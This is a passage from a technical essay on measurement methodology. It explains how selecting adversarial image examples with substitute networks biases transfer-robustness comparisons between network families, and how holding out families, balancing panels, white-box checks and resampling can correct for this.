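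People made more mistakes on the adversarial images than on the unaltered ones. In the cat and dog group, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on the adversarial images than on the unaltered ones, and 22 were less accurate on them than on the upside-down control. The control makes it unlikely that the perturbations confused people only by lowering image quality, though the evidence was weaker for spiders and snakes.

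In another condition, neither option was correct. People might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the intended class more often than chance in all three groups. For these images, Elsayed and colleagues used a slightly larger budget of 40/255 and a looser rule that required an image to fool at least seven of the ten networks.

Selection doesn't undermine the finding that people were affected, because the researchers chose the images for their effect on networks, not on people. But it does limit any claim about whether people or networks are more robust. In the main condition, the researchers kept only images that fooled all ten networks, so people were bound to do better. The very short viewing time, by contrast, makes people look worse, since people with unlimited time generally still saw the original class.

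The experiment also doesn't show that using several networks was necessary, because participants saw no images made on one network and none that had failed the selection rule. Elsayed and colleagues suspect that it was necessary, and illustrate this with a photograph of a cat whose perturbation looks more like a dog when it is made using more networks. But they chose that photograph because the cat already looked somewhat like a dog, and they didn't use it in the experiment.

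Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people images that had fooled networks and asked them to guess the network's answer from a list of labels. People chose the network's label more often than chance, which suggested that human and machine vision have more in common than such images seem to imply. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reassessed these results and found the agreement much weaker and more variable. It depended on the choice of adversarial images and the design of the task, and people showed no agreement with the networks on images made by some well-known methods.

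## How can a comparison avoid the bias?

The simplest remedy is to leave every substitute out of the final ranking, so that no network is scored on examples chosen because they fool it. But then a network used for selection can't be ranked, which is a problem when few networks of its kind exist.

A researcher can use fewer networks by rotating them, scoring each one on examples that fool all the others, but rotation leaves the family bias in place. Suppose a comparison covers three family-1 networks and one family-2 network from the earlier example, where every network's true rate is 37%. Examples that fool two family-1 networks and the family-2 network also fool the third family-1 network 77% of the time. Examples that fool all three family-1 networks fool the family-2 network only 21% of the time. The families therefore appear to differ by 56 percentage points, even though no network was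 used to select its own test examples.

### Holding out and balancing families

A comparison can avoid the bias by holding out whole families, so that each network is scored only on examples chosen without networks from its own family. If each family's examples are chosen using three substitutes from the other family, both families have a rate of 21% and are tied again. This method needs more substitutes, tests each family on a different set of examples, and measures only the weaknesses that the families share.

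Avoiding the bias also requires knowing which networks are related. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tested 18 ImageNet networks of four types. One type was spiking networks, whose units send discrete pulses instead of continuous values. These networks were converted from convolutional ones, so a test that held out the spiking type but kept convolutional substitutes would still include close relatives of the held-out networks.

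Another remedy is to draw substitutes evenly from the families compared, so that all networks face the same examples. With two substitutes from each family, an example passes if it fools all four. An example that works well against family 1 passes with probability 0.9² × 0.2², or 3.24%, and so does one that works well against family 2. Each of the 400 weak examples passes with probability 0.1⁴, so almost none remain. About 19 of the 1,000 examples are left, split evenly between the two strong kinds. A new network from either family misclassifies 90% of one half and 20% of the other, or 55% overall.

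The tie returns, but with 19 examples the measured gap between two networks from different families has a standard error of nearly 20 points. Looser rules keep the balance and lose fewer examples:

| Rule, with two substitutes per family | Examples kept | Rate on a new network of either family | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fools all four | 19 | 55% | 19 points |
| Fools at least three | 181 | 55% | 6 points |
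| Fools at least two | 546 | 53% | 4 points |
| No selection | 1,000 | 37% | 2 points |

To keep even 222 examples under the strictest rule, as the three family-1 substitutes did, a researcher would have to make about 11,400.

Balancing the source networks between families also helps when there is no selection rule. In the results of Mahmood and colleagues, examples made on three convolutional networks fooled ResNet-50 more often than they fooled the transformer ViT-L-16, by an average of 30 points. Examples made on two transformers fooled ViT-L-16 more often, also by an average of 30 points. Giving the two families equal weight makes the gap almost zero. It is partly luck that the gaps cancel so closely, but the result fits the white-box result, in which neither network had any robustness.

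A balanced panel makes the comparison fair only between the families on it. Suppose a third family, not on the panel, has a 37% chance of misclassifying each example, regardless of the example's kind. The two families on the panel have the same true rate, but selection raises their measured rate to 55% and leaves the third family's at 37%, so the third family looks more robust.

### Publishing the full table

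Publishing every source-target result lets readers see how much a ranking depends on the substitute, though it doesn't remove any bias. The table gives a few of Yu and colleagues' results for PGD with a budget of 16/255.

| Target | Examples made on ResNet-50 | Examples made on ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | 49.0% | 11.4% |
| ViT-S/16 (transformer) | 3.8% | 57.6% |
| SNN-Res34 (spiking) | 53.8% | 57.3% |

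The first two networks swap ranks when the source changes, so neither column alone is enough to rank them. Examples from both sources easily fool the spiking network, which is better evidence of a real weakness. However, Yu and colleagues required only their source networks to classify the original images correctly, so some of the spiking network's errors may not come from the attack.

The table should include substitutes that differ in training as well as architecture. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled ConvNeXt-B 8.8% of the time, Swin-B 6.8% and ViT-B 3.0%. Examples made on an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled ConvNeXt-B 68.0% of the time, Swin-B 95.6% and ViT-B 71.4%, so ConvNeXt-B went from the easiest of the three to fool to the hardest.

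Among defended networks, the degree of robustness may matter less. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by white-box robustness and picked one substitute from each tenth of the ranking. The correlation between a substitute's robustness and the success of its examples ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. But with about ten substitutes, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

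A comparison should report results both before and after selection. In the two-family example, this would expose the problem, because the families' rates are equal before selection. It takes little extra work, since the researcher has already made the rejected examples and only has to run them through the target networks. Even a standard success rate may involve some selection. Yu and colleagues count only examples that fooled their source network, which excluded about 7% of the images for one attack on ResNet-50.

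### Attacking each network directly

A white-box attack on each network removes the family bias completely, but it requires access to the weights and an attack that suits each defence.

Combining transfer and white-box attacks can help to explain a low transfer rate. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* divides a target's transfer rate by its white-box rate under the same attack. The next table shows this ratio for three adversarially trained targets, with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the substitute and a budget of 4/255.

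| Target | Transfer rate | White-box rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8.4% | 42.0% | 0.20 |
| Swin-B | 3.6% | 32.4% | 0.11 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 1.4% | 14.2% | 0.10 |

Transferred examples fooled ViT-B six times as often as ConvNeXt-B, but ViT-B's ratio is only twice as high. Much of the difference therefore comes from ViT-B's greater weakness under white-box attack. The ratios are rough because 1.4% of the 500 images is only seven. A poor white-box attack would also make any ratio too high.

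### Measuring how similar two networks are

The family names of two networks are an imperfect guide to how similar they are. In *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023) attacked each of 48 ImageNet networks with examples made on the others. Examples usually transferred better within an architecture, but those made on ConViT also transferred exceptionally well to Twins, which has a very different design.

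They measured similarity with a fingerprinting method from Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *FBI*, which was designed to identify a hidden network from its answers to ordinary images. In its simplest form, it runs both networks on the same images and records whether each answer is right or wrong. The distance between networks $A$ and $B$ is

$$D(A,B) = 1 - \frac{I(A;B)}{\min\big(H(A),\,H(B)\big)}$$

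The entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable one network's record is, and the mutual information $I$ measures how much one record reveals about the other. The distance $D$ is 0 when the records are identical and 1 when they are independent, and similarity is $1 - D$.

The similarity measure corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two networks each classify 160 of 200 images correctly. If their errors are independent, they are both right on about 128 images and both wrong on 8, so they agree on 68% of the images, but their similarity is 0. If they are both right on 150 and both wrong on 30, they agree on 90% and their similarity is 0.40. The images need to be moderately difficult, because all networks give the same answers to very easy ones and nearly random answers to very hard ones.

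Maho and colleagues found that 200 images were enough to measure similarity. They tested how well similarity predicts transfer by scoring attacks on the size of the perturbation needed. A score of 1 matches a white-box attack on the target, and 0 matches a black-box attack that uses 2,000 queries. With one attack method, a randomly chosen source scored −0.16, the source most similar to the target scored 0.18, and the best source for each image scored 0.52. This test excluded sources with the target's own architecture, so it provides little evidence about how well the measure detects closely related networks.

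Similarity between networks can't replace the source-target table, because similarity is the same in both directions and transfer isn't. One network, DPN68b, was a poor source for every target. A researcher should therefore report each target's similarity to the substitutes but not use it to adjust the success rates. If the network that looks more robust is also the least similar to the substitutes, the researcher should also test the ranking with a direct attack.

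Other measures are closer to the attack itself. One is the cosine similarity of two networks' gradients, but it requires defences with usable gradients. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* instead marks each pixel value as positively sensitive, negatively sensitive or insensitive, and compares the resulting maps. For defences that clean the image, it builds the maps by adding random noise and observing how the cleaned image changes.

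### Choosing images on which models disagree

Instead of images that fool every substitute, a researcher can choose images on which the compared models disagree. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, developed this method to find out which networks see most like people. For models $A$ and $B$ and two classes, such as 7 and 3, the basic score of an image $x$ is

$$c(x) = \min\big\{\,p_A(7 \mid x),\; p_B(3 \mid x)\,\big\}$$

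The score is high only if $A$ confidently classifies the image as a 7 and $B$ confidently classifies it as a 3. The version they used also requires each model to give a low probability to the other's answer. They started from random noise, changed the image to raise the score, and kept images that scored at least 0.75. At least one of the two models must be wrong about such an image, and they used people's answers to determine which.

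In the first experiment, 30 people judged 720 of these images, 20 for each pair of nine digit classifiers, along with 100 ordinary digits. They rated how likely each digit was to be present, and Golan and colleagues correlated these ratings with each model's outputs. The best model overall was generative, meaning it estimated how probable an image would be for each digit. For small photographs, the best was a hybrid trained both to classify images and to model how they are distributed. No model predicted people's answers as well as other people's answers did. On ordinary digits, however, the best generative model did worse than conventional classifiers.

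Testing two networks only on the images they disagree about, taken from a fixed pool with known labels, can't change which one makes more errors. An image that both get right or both get wrong adds equally to their totals, so removing it leaves the difference unchanged. In the two-family example, a network from one family and a network from the other would disagree on about 516 of the 1,000 examples, and each would be wrong on half of them. Golan and colleagues created new images instead of filtering a pool, so their rankings don't have this guarantee. Their rankings may also depend on the mix of models, because every model is tested on each image and closely related models tend to share errors.

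The method measures which model's answers best match people's on images the models classify differently. It doesn't measure how often an attacker could fool each model within a perturbation budget, because the images start from noise and have no budget. It also leaves out images that fool both models in the same way, which cross-validation is meant to find.

### Uncertainty from images and from networks

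A test with thousands of images can give a very precise answer that applies to only three substitutes. Suppose a researcher measures the gap between two targets' success rates with each of $k$ substitutes, using the same $N$ images, and averages the results. Ignoring a small term for chance effects specific to one image and one substitute,

$$\text{SE}^2 \approx \frac{\sigma_{\text{sub}}^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{img}}^2}{N}$$

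Here $\sigma_{\text{sub}}$ is the standard deviation of the gap across substitutes, and $\sigma_{\text{img}}$ is its standard deviation across images. Adding images shrinks only the second term. When Mahmood and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with ViT-L-16, the gap ranged from +67 to −45 points across five substitutes, with a standard deviation of about 42. The next table uses that value for $\sigma_{\text{sub}}$ and 72 points, from the two-family example, for $\sigma_{\text{img}}$.

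| Substitutes | Images | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 24.1 points |
| 3 | 100,000 | 24.0 points |
| 12 | 1,000 | 12.2 points |
| 48 | 1,000 | 6.4 points |

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, describe the same limit for repeated training runs. When they simulated runs whose results varied a lot, 95% intervals from resampling only the test images contained the true difference about 53% of the time, and averaging more runs didn't help.

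The alternative is to resample both images and networks, as Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, do for language models. For a transfer test, it would work like this:

1. Record whether each example, made from each image on each substitute, fools each target.
2. Draw as many images as in the original test, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Use the same draw for every network.
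3. Draw substitutes with replacement within each family. If the claim is about a training method and not particular networks, draw separately trained targets too.
4. Recalculate the gap from the drawn images and networks.
5. Repeat at least 1,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Sellam and colleagues show how much the choice of what to resample can matter. They compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, with 25 training runs of each. The p-value, here the share of resamples in which the apparent improvement reversed, was 0.005 when they resampled only the runs and 0.053 when they resampled only the test items. When they resampled both, it was 0.132, so the improvement could easily have been chance.

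The procedure doesn't work well with very few networks. Resampling $n$ networks reduces the estimated variance between them to $(n-1)/n$ of its true value, which is two-thirds for three networks. Knopov and Shvai advise at least five runs per method. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) notes that no resampling method gives exactly the right variance when two sources of randomness cross, though the usual methods overstate it only slightly.

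Resampling can also weaken a strict selection rule. If a resample contains one substitute twice, an example that "fools all three" has fooled only two different networks. A better method is to draw many panels of three different networks from a larger pool and reapply the rule for each panel. Resampling still can't represent families that are missing from the pool, so three similar ResNets may give a narrow interval that gives no information about transformers.

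To show that two networks are equally robust, Knopov and Shvai recommend choosing in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then checking that the whole 90% interval lies within it. A wide interval that includes zero is not enough. In one of their comparisons, two runs per method gave about a 3% chance of passing this test. An 80% chance would have taken 12 runs per method, even if the methods were equal.

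### A reporting checklist

A comparison based on transferred examples should report:

- the architecture, training data, training method and exact weights of every network, and which ones served as substitutes
- how many substitutes came from each family, and how similar they are to each target
- how the researcher chose the source images, and each target's accuracy on them before the attack
- the attack, its computing cost, the perturbation budget, and whether any wrong label counts as success
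- the selection rule, when the researcher fixed it, and how many examples were made and kept
- success rates before and after selection, with their denominators
- the full table of substitutes against targets
- the result of a direct attack on each target, where the weights are available
- an interval that reflects the choice of both images and networks
- whether the examples were saved as ordinary image files before testing, as Wang and colleagues recommend, since some studies test fractional brightness values that such files can't store
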